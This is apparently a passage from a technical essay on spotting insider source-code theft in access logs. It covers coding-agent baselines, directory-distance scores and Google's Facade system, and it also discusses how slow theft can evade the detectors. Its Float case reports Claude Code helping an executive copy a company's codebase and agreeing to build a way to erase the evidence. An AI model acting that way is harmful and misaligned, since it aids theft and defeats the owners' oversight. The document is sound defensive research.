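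Companies set up these accounts in different ways, so the table gives typical arrangements.

| Software | Identity in the log | Regularity | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled build | A service account | Same repositories at the same hours | A fixed list of repositories, hours and machines |
| CI checkout | The CI service's account, or the token of whoever set up the job | Rises and falls with the number of changes | Checkouts per change |
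| Search indexer | A service account | Everything once, then mostly what has changed | A fixed list of machines |
| Coding agent | The agent's own account, or the engineer's | Varies with the task and from run to run | Files read, compared with what the task needed |

A build that runs at two o'clock every night is so predictable that it hardly needs a statistical baseline, and its reads can be checked against a list of expected repositories. If its account reads a repository that is not on the list, or connects from an unfamiliar machine, someone has changed the job or is using its token for something else.

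CI is busier before a release, so a limit on checkouts per day would produce false alerts. The ratio of checkouts to changes is steadier. If each change normally starts three jobs, 40 changes should produce about 120 checkouts. A few extra checkouts could come from reruns of failed tests, but a checkout that matches no change, schedule or rerun needs an explanation.

A search indexer is predictable, but it can hide what people read. Engineers who use a code search tool read the indexer's copy of the code, so the repository log records the indexer's reads but not theirs. The engineers' names and the files they opened have to come from the search tool's own log. Without that log, an engineer could read the whole pricing engine in the search tool and still show 0% coverage in the repository's per-file log.

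### How much code agents read

Coding agents are much less regular. Published figures on how much they read vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), agents accessed an average of only about 1.7 to 2.4 files per benchmark task, although the models included old ones such as Claude 3.5. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, reports a median of 33 to 166 steps per run, depending on the model. A step may open a file, run a test or do something else, so this is not a file count. Experts' solutions to these tasks changed a median of 4.5 files.

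*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of everyday use. It covers 635,886 sessions of agents that run on GitHub's servers and work on public repositories. An average session had 45.6 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command. About 40% of all calls were file operations, or about 18 a session, including edits, searches and repeated views of the same file. An engineer who started five such sessions every working day would add about 1,800 file operations a month to the 600 files she might read herself. The number of files opened could be higher still, because a single search can open thousands.

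A coding agent can also read very different amounts when it repeats the same task. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code 33 tasks and ran each one ten times on each of two versions of the code. In about 72% of these sets of ten runs, the agent took in more than twice as much text in the largest run as in the smallest. The number of files it read varied even more. A jump in reads by an engineer's agent may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

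Their results also suggest counting distinct files rather than every read. On the cleaner version of the code, agents returned 34% less often to files they had already edited, but read only 3% more distinct files. A team that tidied its code could therefore change its total reads noticeably while barely changing its count of distinct files.

### Why excluding machine accounts leaves a gap

Some detectors cover only people. Google's Facade, for instance, scores the activity of "unique human identities" (Kantchelian et al.). That is reasonable if something else monitors automated activity, but people start many automated jobs and can read their output.

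An engineer who can start a build can often download the files it produces. If the build packages the pricing engine's source code, the repository log records a read by the build account, and the engineer downloads the code from the build system. A company that dropped machine accounts from its baseline would miss the only repository log entry connected with her download.

Treating the engineer as having read everything her jobs read would be the opposite mistake. When she changes one line of payments code, CI may read 10,000 files and return the word "passed", which teaches her nothing about what is in them. What matters is which contents reached her. If *D* is the set of files that she opened directly, and *O*(*j*) is the set of files whose contents job *j* passed on to her, her full set of reads is

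*A* = *D* ∪ *O*(1) ∪ … ∪ *O*(*n*),

where *n* is the number of jobs she started. The company can then calculate the new-file count and coverage from *A*. For a test run that reports only success or failure, *O*(*j*) is empty. For a job that produces a large archive, the company may have to assume that the archive contains every file the job read.

### Tying each job to a person and a task

To calculate *A*, the company has to know who started each job. For CI, this is usually the author of the change. For a scheduled build, it can be the person who last edited the job's definition. An agent should have its own account, with a record of who gave it the task and what the task was.

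GitHub's cloud agents roughly follow this pattern. Richards and colleagues found that the account attached to a run names the agent, such as "copilot-swe-agent", while the session record keeps the user and the event that triggered the session. Nearly 30% of sessions began when someone mentioned the agent in a comment on a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review, and another 18% when someone assigned it an issue, such as a bug report. About 2% followed a failed automated run or an alert from a scanning tool, so no person asked for them directly. A company would need a rule for who is responsible for those sessions, such as the repository's owner.

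This information may be awkward to collect. GitHub's documented interface for agent tasks left out the trigger and the link to the run, so Richards and colleagues had to use an undocumented one. The session record also often lacked the text of the request, although the detailed log might include it.

Once the company has the task, it can compare the agent's reads with the files the task plausibly needed. These include the files the agent changed, their tests, the code they call or that calls them, and anything named in the request. Suppose the payments engineer asks her agent to fix a rounding error. The task would explain it opening 40 payments files and the five pricing files that supply the prices, but not another 300 pricing files. One such run is weak evidence because agents' reading varies so much, but the evidence gets stronger if her unrelated tasks keep producing unexplained reads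 in the same subsystem. The comparison is more reliable when a colleague assigned the task or reviewed the result, because otherwise the only account of the task is the engineer's own.

Vendors of behavior analytics have begun to cover agents. Abnormal's *The Insider with an AI Accomplice* describes a product that profiles each identity, human or agent, so that an employee who uses an assistant to gather unusual amounts of sensitive data stands out. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. Separate profiles also require separate identities, and agents routinely run on shared accounts, according to *The New Insider* from Pillar Security, another vendor. *The New Insider* cites a 2026 Gartner forecast that 60% of enterprises will give agents unique identities linked to human supervisors by 2030. If the forecast is right, many companies will lack such identities for several years.

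### Agents that use an engineer's own login

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop may have no account of its own and use whatever logins she has open. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that needed details of a company's Amazon cloud systems and used the engineer's open login to get them. The anecdote promotes a security product, but it shows that an ordinary task can lead an agent to send requests in an engineer's name.

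This kind of use may be much more common than use of the agents that GitHub labels. Trivedi and Schmitt cite a 2026 survey that found traces of agents in 22–29% of 128,018 GitHub projects, while Richards and colleagues found tasks for GitHub's cloud agents in 2.18% of the 1.9 million public repositories they checked. The gap is large, but the samples differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

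A coding agent's effect on an engineer's baseline depends on which log is used. If the engineer has a full Git clone, her agent reads the files on her laptop and the server records nothing new. A cloud agent starts each session in a new sandbox (a temporary, isolated environment) and needs a copy of the code there, so the number of clones may rise sharply while the number of distinct repositories stays the same. In a per-file log, whether on the server or the laptop, an agent that uses her login adds its reads to hers.

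A laptop log can separate people's reads from automated ones if it records which program opened each file, but the program's name may not be enough. In the sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analyzes, both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran commands more often than they used tools for reading or editing files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) treats "cat", a standard command that prints a file, as Codex's equivalent of Claude Code's reading tool. If an agent runs "cat", the log would show the same program name as if the engineer had typed the command, so the company also has to record which program started "cat".

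The agent's transcript is a better record because it contains the engineer's requests as well as the agent's actions. Collecting transcripts is practical. *SWE-chat* (2026) includes almost 18,000 sessions, with about 2 million tool calls, from developers who turned on a logging tool. These developers were volunteers and early adopters, but an employer could install similar logging on its own machines. It should store the transcripts centrally, because engineers could alter or delete transcripts kept only on their laptops.

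### The Float case

Float Technologies, a four-person start-up in Copenhagen, alleges that its former chief technology officer had Claude Code copy its entire codebase to his private accounts. *Claude Code Helped a Startup's Ex-CTO Copy Its Entire Codebase* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation and the company's statement of December 3, 2026. On January 14, 2026, the executive asked the agent to back up his work computer and mirror every project in Float's GitHub account to his own. The agent proposed an automatic system and agreed to include a way to erase the evidence. He approved the plan within hours, according to the Chinese news report *初创科技公司CTO偷走公司全部代码，帮他干活的AI反手破案* (凤凰网, 2026). He has admitted copying the data but says he never profited from it. No court has tested the allegations.

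This was a quick copy rather than gradual accumulation, although the plan included keeping the copy up to date. It came to light after the founders discovered in April that he had activated promotional AI credits, worth perhaps $100,000, that the company was saving for later. They suspended him and fired him the next day. He had wiped the laptop he returned, but they found about 3 GB of Claude Code transcripts on it and had their own Claude agent review them. The agent found the discussions of the backup and reported that the leftover records were enough to rebuild a deleted list of the copied files, according to 凤凰网.

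A behavioral baseline would have been of little use at Float, because the chief technology officer had at most three peers to be compared with and had a reason to open all the code. At a larger company, a fixed limit would probably have caught such a sudden copy. The transcripts showed what he had asked for, which an access log could not have done, but the founders had them only because he had left them on the laptop. According to Faisal, the lessons Float drew include logging agents centrally and dealing with an employee's agents when the employee leaves.

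### From 600 files a month to 6,000

Suppose the payments engineer starts using an agent under her own login, and a per-file log now records 6,000 files a month under her name instead of 600. That is more than one would expect from the average GitHub session, but it is possible if the log counts every file that a search opens. An old limit of 1,200 files, twice her usual number, would flag her and every colleague who had also started using an agent. If the company raised the limit to 12,000 to stop these alerts, an engineer without an agent could read all 1,200 pricing files in a day and stay far below it.

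Now suppose she also opens and copies 100 pricing files a month, beginning in the month she gets the agent. To keep the arithmetic simple, let her ordinary work with the agent cover a random 6,000 of the 10,000 files in the payments repository each month, and none of the pricing engine. If the record of past reads starts with the agent, the new-file count from ordinary work in month *t* is about

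*N*(*t*) = 6,000 × 0.4^(*t* − 1),

because each month leaves 40% of the unread files still unread. The count falls from 6,000 in the first month to 2,400 in the second and 61 in the sixth.

| Measure | Before the agent | Sixth month with the agent | Sixth month with the agent and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read in the month | 600 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| New-file count | 300 | 61 | 161 |
| Files she opened herself | 600 | 600 | 700 |
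| Coverage of the pricing engine | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The total number of files read is now nearly useless for detecting extra reads. Before the agent, 100 extra files would have raised the total by 17%. Now they raise it by less than 2%, and the agent's ordinary variation could easily hide an increase that small.

The new-file count is useless at first, when 100 pricing files don't stand out among 6,000 others, but by the sixth month it is more informative than it was before she started using the agent. By then the agent has read nearly all the code around her work, so any new file is likely to come from elsewhere. This model is optimistic because real agents don't pick files at random, teams keep adding files, and an agent that searches the whole company's code may keep finding new ones for years.

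The number of files she opened herself is still not very informative, and the company can calculate it only if it can separate her reads from the agent's. The copying also wouldn't show up in that number if the agent opened the pricing files for her, but comparing the agent's reads with its tasks would still detect it.

Coverage gives the clearest signal in the table, but only because the agent's ordinary work doesn't touch the pricing code. If every engineer's agent searches the entire codebase, everyone's coverage soon reaches 100% and no longer distinguishes one engineer from another. The company can reduce this problem by counting only files whose contents a search returned, not those it merely scanned for a match. A transcript usually shows which files were returned, but a server log that records every file sent to the agent can't separate the two.

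### Resetting baselines after agents arrive

When a team adopts agents, its old records no longer describe normal work. The company should reset rates, such as files read per month, but keep totals, such as coverage, because resetting those could hide gradual accumulation. If the payments engineer had already read 600 of the 1,200 pricing files, a full reset would put her coverage back to zero, and she could read the rest without the detector ever showing more than 50%. The company should also mark which later reads came from an agent, so that a sudden rise in coverage isn't mistaken for a person's reading.

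After engineers start using agents, their new access rates take time to settle. Until then, the company can compare engineers who began using agents in the same month, much as Eldardiry and colleagues discount a change in behavior that people in similar jobs share. This requires a record of when each engineer started using agents.

Resetting the baseline once is unlikely to be enough, because agent use keeps changing. In the public repositories that Richards and colleagues studied, sessions on GitHub's cloud agent platform peaked at about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September. A team's setup can also change how much its agents read. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* reports that adding a file of instructions for agents to a repository significantly increased how much of the codebase they explored. If a detector attributes those reads to engineers, the whole team's access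 might appear to broaden on the day the file is added.

Even a change in logging can look like a change in behavior. Between November 24 and December 8, 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in the GitHub data were requests for code review, a type that was rare before and after. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded review requests as agent sessions. Developers may have done nothing differently, but a baseline built on those two weeks would have been wrong. Companies therefore need to record the dates of new models, instruction files and logging rules alongside the access data. If such changes come every month or two, monthly rates may never be stable long enough to reveal someone who takes five files a day, and the detector will have to rely mainly on totals.

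## Scoring access against an engineer's own history and the code's directory tree

Access totals are more informative if each file is weighted by its distance from the engineer's work. A relevance score measures that distance, so for a payments engineer, reading 100 pricing files can count for more than reading 100 payments files.

Gates and colleagues tested this idea on their year of logs from about 2,000 users, whose repository held 512,000 files in 133,000 directories. Each log line gave the time, user, action and file name, and they kept only file reads. They used the first period of the year as an initial history, the next ten for training and the last for testing. They had no record of who had permission to open which files, so their scores depend entirely on where the files are and who has read them.

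### The distance between two files

The crudest score for comparing two files is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are different. When a file is compared with everything an engineer has read, it gets 0 if the engineer has read it before and 1 if not, so the total is the number of new files. A new file in the engineer's own directory counts as much as one at the other end of the tree.

To do better, Gates and colleagues use the lowest common ancestor of two files, which is the deepest directory that contains them both. Let *f* be the file someone has just opened, *g* a file from that person's history, and *a* their lowest common ancestor. If *d*(*f*, *a*) is the number of steps from *f* up to *a*, the score is

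score(*f*, *g*) = log(*d*(*f*, *a*) + 1) / log(*d*(*f*, root) + 1).

Suppose the engineer opens payments/cards/refunds/rounding.py, which is four levels below the root. The denominator is log 5, and the numerator depends on the distance from this file up to the nearest directory that also contains the earlier file.

| Earlier file | Steps up to the shared directory | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same file | 0 | 0 |
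| Another file in "refunds" | 1 | 0.43 |
| A file elsewhere in "cards" | 2 | 0.68 |
| A file elsewhere in "payments" | 3 | 0.86 |
| A file outside "payments" | 4 | 1 |

The logarithm makes the score fairer to shallow files. Without it, the score would be the number of steps divided by the depth, so a file two levels deep would score 0.5 against its neighbor and a file eight levels deep would score 0.125. With the logarithm, the scores are 0.63 and 0.32, which is still uneven but less so.

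Files can also be related without being close together. A specification may be in a documentation directory far from the code that implements it, although the same people read both. For such pairs, Gates and colleagues tried a score based on shared users. If *U*(*f*) is the set of people who have read *f*, then

score(*f*, *g*) = 1 − |*U*(*f*) ∩ *U*(*g*)| / |*U*(*f*) ∪ *U*(*g*)|.

If ten people have read the specification, eight have read the code and six have read both, the two sets contain twelve people and the score is 6/12, or 0.5. A file that nobody has read yet has no set of users to compare, which is a problem in a repository where engineers add files every day.

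### From one file to a month of reading

If an engineer has 1,000 files in her history, comparing a newly opened file with each of them produces 1,000 scores, which the detector must combine into one. Gates and colleagues tried taking the minimum, the average, and the average of the ten lowest. The minimum is the distance to the nearest file she has read before, so having read a single nearby file is enough to make the new one look familiar.

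The average did poorly, though they had thought it might work well because it gives more weight to the parts of the tree where a person reads most. It also conflicts with two properties they wanted from a score: a file someone has already read should score low, and a longer history should never raise a file's score. Under the average, a payments file that an engineer opens every day gets a higher score whenever she reads something unrelated.

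The last step is to combine the scores for all the files in a period. If a person reads *M* different files *f*(1), …, *f*(*M*), and *H* is that person's history, then

sum score = score(*f*(1), *H*) + … + score(*f*(*M*), *H*),

and the average score is the sum divided by *M*. The sum grows with the amount of reading, which makes sense if the worry is theft, but it also swings wildly because people's reading does. The average is steadier and always lies between 0 and 1.

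In an ordinary month, the payments engineer might read 600 files, half of which she has read before. If the new ones are all four levels deep and next to files she knows, her sum score is 300 × 0.43, or about 129, and her average is 0.22. If she also reads 100 pricing files for the first time, all in a separate top-level directory, her sum rises to 229 and her average to 0.33. That is a 77% increase in the sum, while the number of new files rises by 33% and the number of files read by only 17%. Using the directory tree can therefore make a change in access easier to see than counting files, though the example is tidier than real work, where some innocent new files are also far from the ones an engineer knows.

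### How well the tree predicts what people read

The whole approach assumes that engineers mostly read near where they have read before. Gates and colleagues checked this by setting a series of thresholds. For each one, they compared the share of the files users actually opened that scored below it with the share of all the files in the repository that did. A good score lets through most of the real reading and little of everything else. The minimum with the logarithmic formula was one of the two best combinations at every threshold. (The other was a closely related logarithmic version.)

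This was one company's repository, and another company's directories might be much messier. Research on code review gives some independent support. In *Who Should Review My Code?*, Thongtanunam, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2015) recommended reviewers for a change by finding people who had reviewed files with similar paths. They tested this on 42,045 reviews from four open-source projects, each with 63 to 202 reviewers. The top ten suggestions included a correct reviewer in 79% of cases.

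Ten suggestions is generous, though. *Who Should Review This Change?* describes a system that also analyzes the text of the review request. On the same number of reviews from the same projects, its first suggestion was right 52% of the time, a 61% improvement over file paths alone. That implies paths alone got the first suggestion right only about a third of the time. File location is useful evidence of who works on what, but it leaves a lot out. Reading is probably harder to predict than reviewing, because people usually review code they already understand but often read unfamiliar code to learn how it works.

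The method also needs a directory tree. Kantchelian and colleagues describe it as specific to file systems, but Gates and colleagues suggest that links between web pages could replace the directories. They did not test this. Whether it works would matter in a case like Ding's, where the documents were on an intranet. The basic idea has also reached commercial security. *Mechanism for profiling user and group accesses to content repository* (Sawhney and Ganesh, 2015), a patent assigned to the security company Symantec, describes measuring unusual access by distance between folders and by distance between groups in an organization's hierarchy.

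### Comparing with everyone else's history

An engineer controls her own access history, so if she opens one pricing file in advance, every other file in that directory will look like a neighbor of a file she has already used.

Gates and colleagues therefore also score each person's current reading against every other user's history. Let *x*(*i*, *j*) be the average score of the files user *i* reads now, measured against user *j*'s history. Each engineer then has a row of about 2,000 numbers. One engineer's scores might be low against most payments engineers' histories and high against most pricing developers' histories. The row describes her place in the company, much as distances to known landmarks describe a location on a map.

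The detector averages her rows from past periods and measures the new row's distance from that average. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. Gates and colleagues then multiply the distance by the new-file count, so that someone who reads a thousand new files ranks above someone who reads three.

The table shows a worked example with invented numbers and only three histories: the engineer's own, a teammate's and a pricing developer's. All files are four levels deep, and the 1,200 pricing files are in one directory. The teammate has read a third of the engineer's usual 600 files and knows the directories of the rest. The pricing developer has read half of the pricing engine and nothing in payments.

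| Her reading this month | Score against her own history | Against the teammate's | Against the pricing developer's | Distance from her usual row | New files × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual work | 0.22 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual work and all 1,200 pricing files | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.31 | About 460 |
| The same, with one pricing file already in her history | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.25 | About 370 |

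One earlier read halves the score against her own history. The other two columns stay the same because they depend on what other people have read. The combined measure falls by only a fifth, and with 2,000 histories instead of three it would barely change.

### The simulated thefts

The logs contained no confirmed thefts to test on, so Gates and colleagues simulated some by picking directories at random and adding every file under them to the list of files a user had read in the final period. Ten of the simulated thefts had 500 to 1,000 files, twelve had 1,000 to 2,500, and two had more than 5,000.

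They ran the test for two kinds of insider. The "impetuous" insider does nothing unusual until the final period, like an employee who has just learned of a layoff. The "patient" insider prepares by reading some of the target files in advance. They tried several amounts of preparation but report only the single-file version, because reading one file had nearly as much effect as most of the other amounts.

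Without preparation, the best measure for thefts of 500 to 1,000 files was the average score against the person's own history. For larger thefts, it was the comparison with everyone's histories, multiplied by the new-file count. The new-file count alone also did well, as expected, since the average user reads about 300 new files and the theft adds a thousand or more.

Preparation made the scores that used only a person's own history less effective. The sum declined less than the average, because stealing more files always increases it. The comparison with everyone's histories hardly changed. It detected about 80% of prepared thefts of 1,000 to 2,500 files at a false positive rate of 2.5%. The new-file count detected the same share at a false positive rate just under 5%.

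Nearly halving the false alerts is a real improvement, though Gates and colleagues concede that 2.5% may still be too high for some organizations. (How many alerts would be genuine also depends on how rare theft is.)

The 80% figure comes from only twelve different directories. Gates and colleagues seem to have added each theft to every user's record in turn, which would give thousands of simulated cases, but a directory that is easy to notice would be easy to notice in most of them. The largest size class has two directories, so it shows little beyond the obvious point that huge thefts stand out. The simulated thefts also took whole directories, while an insider who wanted a working copy of one product might need files from several parts of the tree.

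Some of the same researchers later worked on a system that IBM used itself. Chari, Habeck and colleagues (2016) describe it in *A platform and analytics for usage and entitlement analytics*. It used statistical models of each user's activity to monitor source code repositories and other systems. They tested it with more than six years of activity and several exercises in which people played attackers, and they report very low false positive rates. This is encouraging evidence that profiling can work outside an experiment, but it comes from the company that built the system and doesn't establish how well the system detects slow theft.

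### The patient attacker takes everything at once

Gates and colleagues use "patient" to describe an attacker who prepares early and then takes all the files in the final period. They did not test an insider who spreads the collection itself over months, which is the case that matters most for gradual accumulation. Even their smallest thefts added at least 500 files in one period, five times what the payments engineer takes in a month.

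The formulas suggest that spreading the theft over several months would lower her score considerably. In the first month, her 100 pricing files are far from anything in her history and add 100 to her sum score. By the second month, those files are part of her history, so the new pricing files next to them score only 0.43 each and add 43.

The comparison with everyone's histories should resist this better, since her colleagues' histories have not changed. But 100 pricing files among 700 would barely change her row. In the three-history example, it would be 0.25, 0.39 and 0.89, only 0.01 from her usual row. Multiplying that distance by her 400 new files gives about 4, compared with 460 for taking everything at once. Real engineers' rows probably vary by more than 0.01 from month to month.

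Even this small distance would not last, because the detector learns her usual row from past periods. If she has been collecting throughout them, her usual row already includes the pricing files. The method resists an insider who adds one misleading file to her own history, but it was not designed for one who has been stealing files throughout that history.

A company could keep the reference fixed, for instance by comparing this month's row with the average from before last year. That would stop her collecting from being treated as normal, but it would also flag many colleagues whose jobs had changed since then. The 2014 experiments can't show how good or bad that tradeoff would be, because they included no slow theft. A researcher could test this fairly easily with the same kind of data by dividing each of the twelve directories into ten equal parts, adding one part to each training period,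 and measuring recall again.

### New hires and people who change teams

A new hire has no history, and Gates and colleagues want files to score high against an empty history. Accessing 600 files in the first month would therefore produce a sum score of up to 600, compared with 129 for the established payments engineer. New hires also have good reasons to read widely. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a review of 32 studies, notes that they have to understand large and complex code in a short time.

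It seems better to score new people against their team's history than to wait a month or two before scoring them, because whatever they read in those months would become their baseline. If the company scores a new payments engineer against everything her teammates have read, payments files will score 0 or 0.43 and pricing files will mostly still score 1. But if one teammate once read pricing files while tracing a bug, those files will look familiar for the whole team. The company could reduce this problem by counting a directory as familiar only if at least two or three teammates have read files in it. Gates and colleagues did not test scoring against a team's history, so this is only a suggestion.

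Kantchelian and colleagues describe each person by the coworkers they currently share meetings and code reviews with, so their detector can score someone who has no access history.

An engineer who moves from payments to the search team looks much like a new hire, except that her history is of different code. Nearly every file she opens in the first month will score 1. By the second month, most of her new files will be next to ones she has already read, and her scores should settle. Gates and colleagues suggest interpreting the jump by comparing her reading with other people's histories. If it departs from her own past but fits theirs, it may be legitimate. They also acknowledge that an average row works less well for a person who does different jobs in different periods. The transfer date, which the company's personnel records should contain, would explain most of these alerts more simply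 than any formula.

A reorganization produces extra false alerts, but suppressing the alerts completely would be a mistake because the real risk may also be higher then. *Stopping the insider at the gates* (2018) analyzes 22 years of version control records of which engineers changed which components, and finds more anomalies after events such as a limited restructuring. The records cover changes to code rather than reads, and the study does not treat the anomalies as proof of insider threats. Some engineers may have been unhappy about the restructuring, while others may simply have had new work to do.

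Every payments file she read before changing teams is still in her history, so it scores 0 if she opens it again, even a year later. If the company forgot to remove her old permissions, she could keep reading those files indefinitely without raising her score. Limiting the history to a recent window, such as six months, would fix this, because the old files would eventually count as unfamiliar. It would also make some innocent people's rarely used files look new, so the company might shorten the window only for people who have changed teams.

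### Build engineers and others who read everything

Scoring a file by its minimum distance from an engineer's history makes build engineers hard to monitor, because their jobs require such broad reading. If a build engineer has read at least one file in every directory, no file can be further from her history than a file in the same directory. Reading the entire pricing engine for the first time would then add at most about 517 to her sum score, instead of the 1,200 it could add for someone in payments. Using the average distance would make her look suspicious every month, because nearly every file is far from most of what she has read.

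Debugging has the same effect, though milder. An engineer who once traced an error into the pricing engine has pricing files in her history for as long as the company keeps it, just like the prepared insider in the experiments. Many experienced engineers must have histories like this without having planned it. Comparing engineers with their own past is therefore a weak test even if no insider knows how the detector works. Coding agents that use an engineer's login make the problem worse, because their searches also become part of her history.

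The comparison with everyone's histories should work better here. A build engineer who normally reads a little of everything has a fairly even row, and a month spent mostly on the pricing engine would move her noticeably closer to the pricing developers. But someone who already reads most of the code every month has almost no room to deviate. The company can shrink that group by running builds under machine accounts, so the people who maintain the builds don't need to read every file themselves. For those who remain, it would probably learn more from checking each visit to a sensitive subsystem against a bug report or a build failure than from measuring distance in the directory tree.

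## Comparing engineers with their peers: Google's Facade system

An engineer has much less influence over her colleagues' access than over her own access history. But a company that compares her with her colleagues has to decide which colleagues to include, and no choice is obviously right. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) used data on about 5,500 people and treated the peer group as a detector setting, like the features or the time period.

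### Who counts as a peer

The simplest peer group is everyone who reports to the same manager. The personnel system already lists them, and the payments engineer's eight teammates mostly read payments code. But a manager's team can include people with quite different jobs, and it leaves out people elsewhere in the company whom an engineer works with every day. If the payments engineer spends a year on a joint project with the pricing team, her legitimate reading will look unusual next to her teammates'.

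Grouping engineers by job title tends to make the peer group too broad. A large company may have thousands of software engineers whose work has little in common, so almost every file is read by some of them.

Grouping people who use the same repositories matches their work more closely, but it is partly circular. An insider who reads pricing code every week is using the same repository as the pricing developers, so the detector may start to treat them as her peers. If a company has a single repository, this method puts everyone in the same peer group.

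A history of code reviews is harder to build up just by reading code, because each review involves another person. Reviews also show work across teams that an organization chart misses. But new hires have no reviews yet, and managers and designers may never have many. Meetings cover these people, but a company-wide meeting connects everybody unless the software gives large meetings less weight.

Peer groups can also be built from access logs. Chen and Malin (2011) did this for shared systems such as hospital records, where the people treating a patient change constantly and a person's role is a poor guide to which records they will open. Their method links users who have opened the same records, finds communities in the resulting network, and measures how far each user is from their nearest neighbors, so that users whose access fits no community stand out.

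That evaluates each person as a whole, which is a problem if most of what the person does is innocent. The payments engineer reads 600 files for her job and 100 pricing files, so most of her links are still to the payments team, and she would probably stay in its community.

A more local version compares the people who have opened one file. Suppose four pricing developers and the payments engineer have all opened it. The similarity is 0.8 between any two developers and 0.1 between the payments engineer and each developer, so the average over all ten pairs is 0.52. Leaving her out raises the average to 0.8, while leaving out one of the developers lowers it to 0.45. A single file is therefore enough to show that her access is unusual.

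### What Facade compares

Facade also judges single accesses, but it combines several kinds of peers instead of choosing one. Google has used it since 2018. Kantchelian and colleagues, who presented Facade at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, write that within weeks it uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected. Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025) said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, that the system scanned billions of events a day, and presented an open-source version.

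An event is one person using one resource, such as a document, a database table or an internal web service. Facade describes the person mainly by a weighted list of colleagues, which it updates daily.

| Colleagues on the list | Weight |
|---|---|
| People in the same meetings | Higher for frequent meetings, lower for large ones |
| Code review partners | Higher for frequent and recent reviews |
| People with the same manager, or the same manager's manager | Half as much if they share only the manager's manager |
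| People in the same cost center, an accounting unit | Equal |

The description also includes the person's job family and roughly how long they have worked at Google. Private meetings don't count.

Facade describes a resource by the people who have used it. If one pricing developer has opened a document six times, another three times and a manager once, Facade describes the document as those three names with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It does not use the document's text or whether a person viewed the document or shared it. Facade can therefore handle a document created after Google trained the model, as long as someone has already opened it.

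Neural networks then convert each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One network handles people, and each type of resource has its own. All the embeddings have the same length, so the software can compare a person with a resource. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two embeddings, the same measure that Gates and colleagues used to compare rows of scores.

If each embedding had only two numbers, the payments engineer's might be (0.96, 0.28), a payments document's (1, 0) and a pricing document's (0, 1). Her score would be 0.04 for the payments document (1 − 0.96) and 0.72 for the pricing document (1 − 0.28). Real embeddings are much longer, and their individual numbers have no such obvious meaning.

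Facade includes an engineer's past reading only in its descriptions of the resources she has already opened, not in its description of her. A year of reading pricing documents therefore doesn't make such reading normal for her, though it would in a detector based on her own history.

This should also help with people who change teams. When an engineer moves from payments to search, her meetings and reviews change, and her description changes with them. If she is still opening payments documents a year later, she will share few colleagues with their other users, so the accesses should start to look unusual. Under the directory scores of Gates and colleagues, files she had read before would still have scored 0.

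### Training on mismatched pairs

Google had too few known attacks to train a model on, and Kantchelian and colleagues expected the next attack to look different anyway, so they created artificial examples of suspicious access by shuffling real access records. For example, if a payments engineer opened a payments plan and a chip designer opened a chip schedule, swapping the documents would pair the engineer with the chip schedule and the designer with the payments plan.

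Training adjusts the networks so that the embeddings in real pairs move closer together and those in mismatched pairs move apart. Training used ten mismatched pairs for every real one.

Kantchelian and colleagues show mathematically what this teaches the model. Let *P*(*a*, *c*) be the share of all events in which someone with description *c* opens resource *a*, and let *P*(*a*) and *P*(*c*) be the shares of events that involve that resource and that kind of person. The lift is

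lift(*a*, *c*) = *P*(*a*, *c*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*c*)).

A lift of 1 means this kind of person opens the resource as often as chance would predict. Under idealized conditions, a model that has learned perfectly from mismatched pairs ranks events by lift, giving the highest anomaly score to events with the lowest lift.

The table gives an invented example with 10,000 events in total.

| People and resource | Events by these people | Events on this resource | Events with both | Lift |
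|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments engineers, payments documents | 1,000 | 400 | 360 | 9 |
| Payments engineers, one obscure payments document | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Pricing developers, pricing documents | 500 | 100 | 90 | 18 |
| Payments engineers, pricing documents | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |

In the last row, payments engineers account for a tenth of all events, so chance would give them 10 of the 100 events on pricing documents, but they have only 2. Shuffling all 10,000 events once would produce this combination about 10 times among the mismatched pairs, compared with twice among the real ones, so a model should assign odds of five to one that such a pair is mismatched. The ratio of the real count to the shuffled count, about 0.2, is the combination's lift.

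The obscure payments document shows why lift is better than rarity. Few people open it, but everyone who does works on payments, so opening it is normal for a payments engineer. A detector that flagged rare accesses would constantly flag normal ones like this, because most files in a large company have few readers.

Some mismatched pairs are ordinary, because swapping the documents of two engineers on the same team produces two accesses that could easily have happened. Kantchelian and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding real pairs to the mismatched ones until the real pairs made up as much as 5% of the set. The model still detected the simulated attacks, and its best results improved slightly.

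Lift measures only whether an access fits the person. A payments engineer who opens the chip team's lunch schedule may get as high a score as one who opens the team's unreleased designs, so the company needs another way to tell which resources are valuable.

### From single events to a person's score

Even a good model makes mistakes on some of Google's billions of events, and the mistakes collect at the top of the ranking. To remove some of them, Facade drops an event, even a high-scoring one, if other people with similar colleagues opened similar resources at around the same time. The published version required only one other person. Such people probably share a business reason, for instance because the payments team has just joined a pricing project.

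The filter made no noticeable difference for documents. For database tables, it nearly halved the number of events an analyst would have to examine to find the first simulated attack, and for internal web and service requests it cut the number more than twentyfold.

The next step is to combine each person's remaining events from the past seven days. Simply adding the scores would penalize anyone who does a lot, and a single page can trigger dozens of further requests in the log. Facade therefore groups a person's events into clusters of similar ones and counts only the highest score in each cluster:

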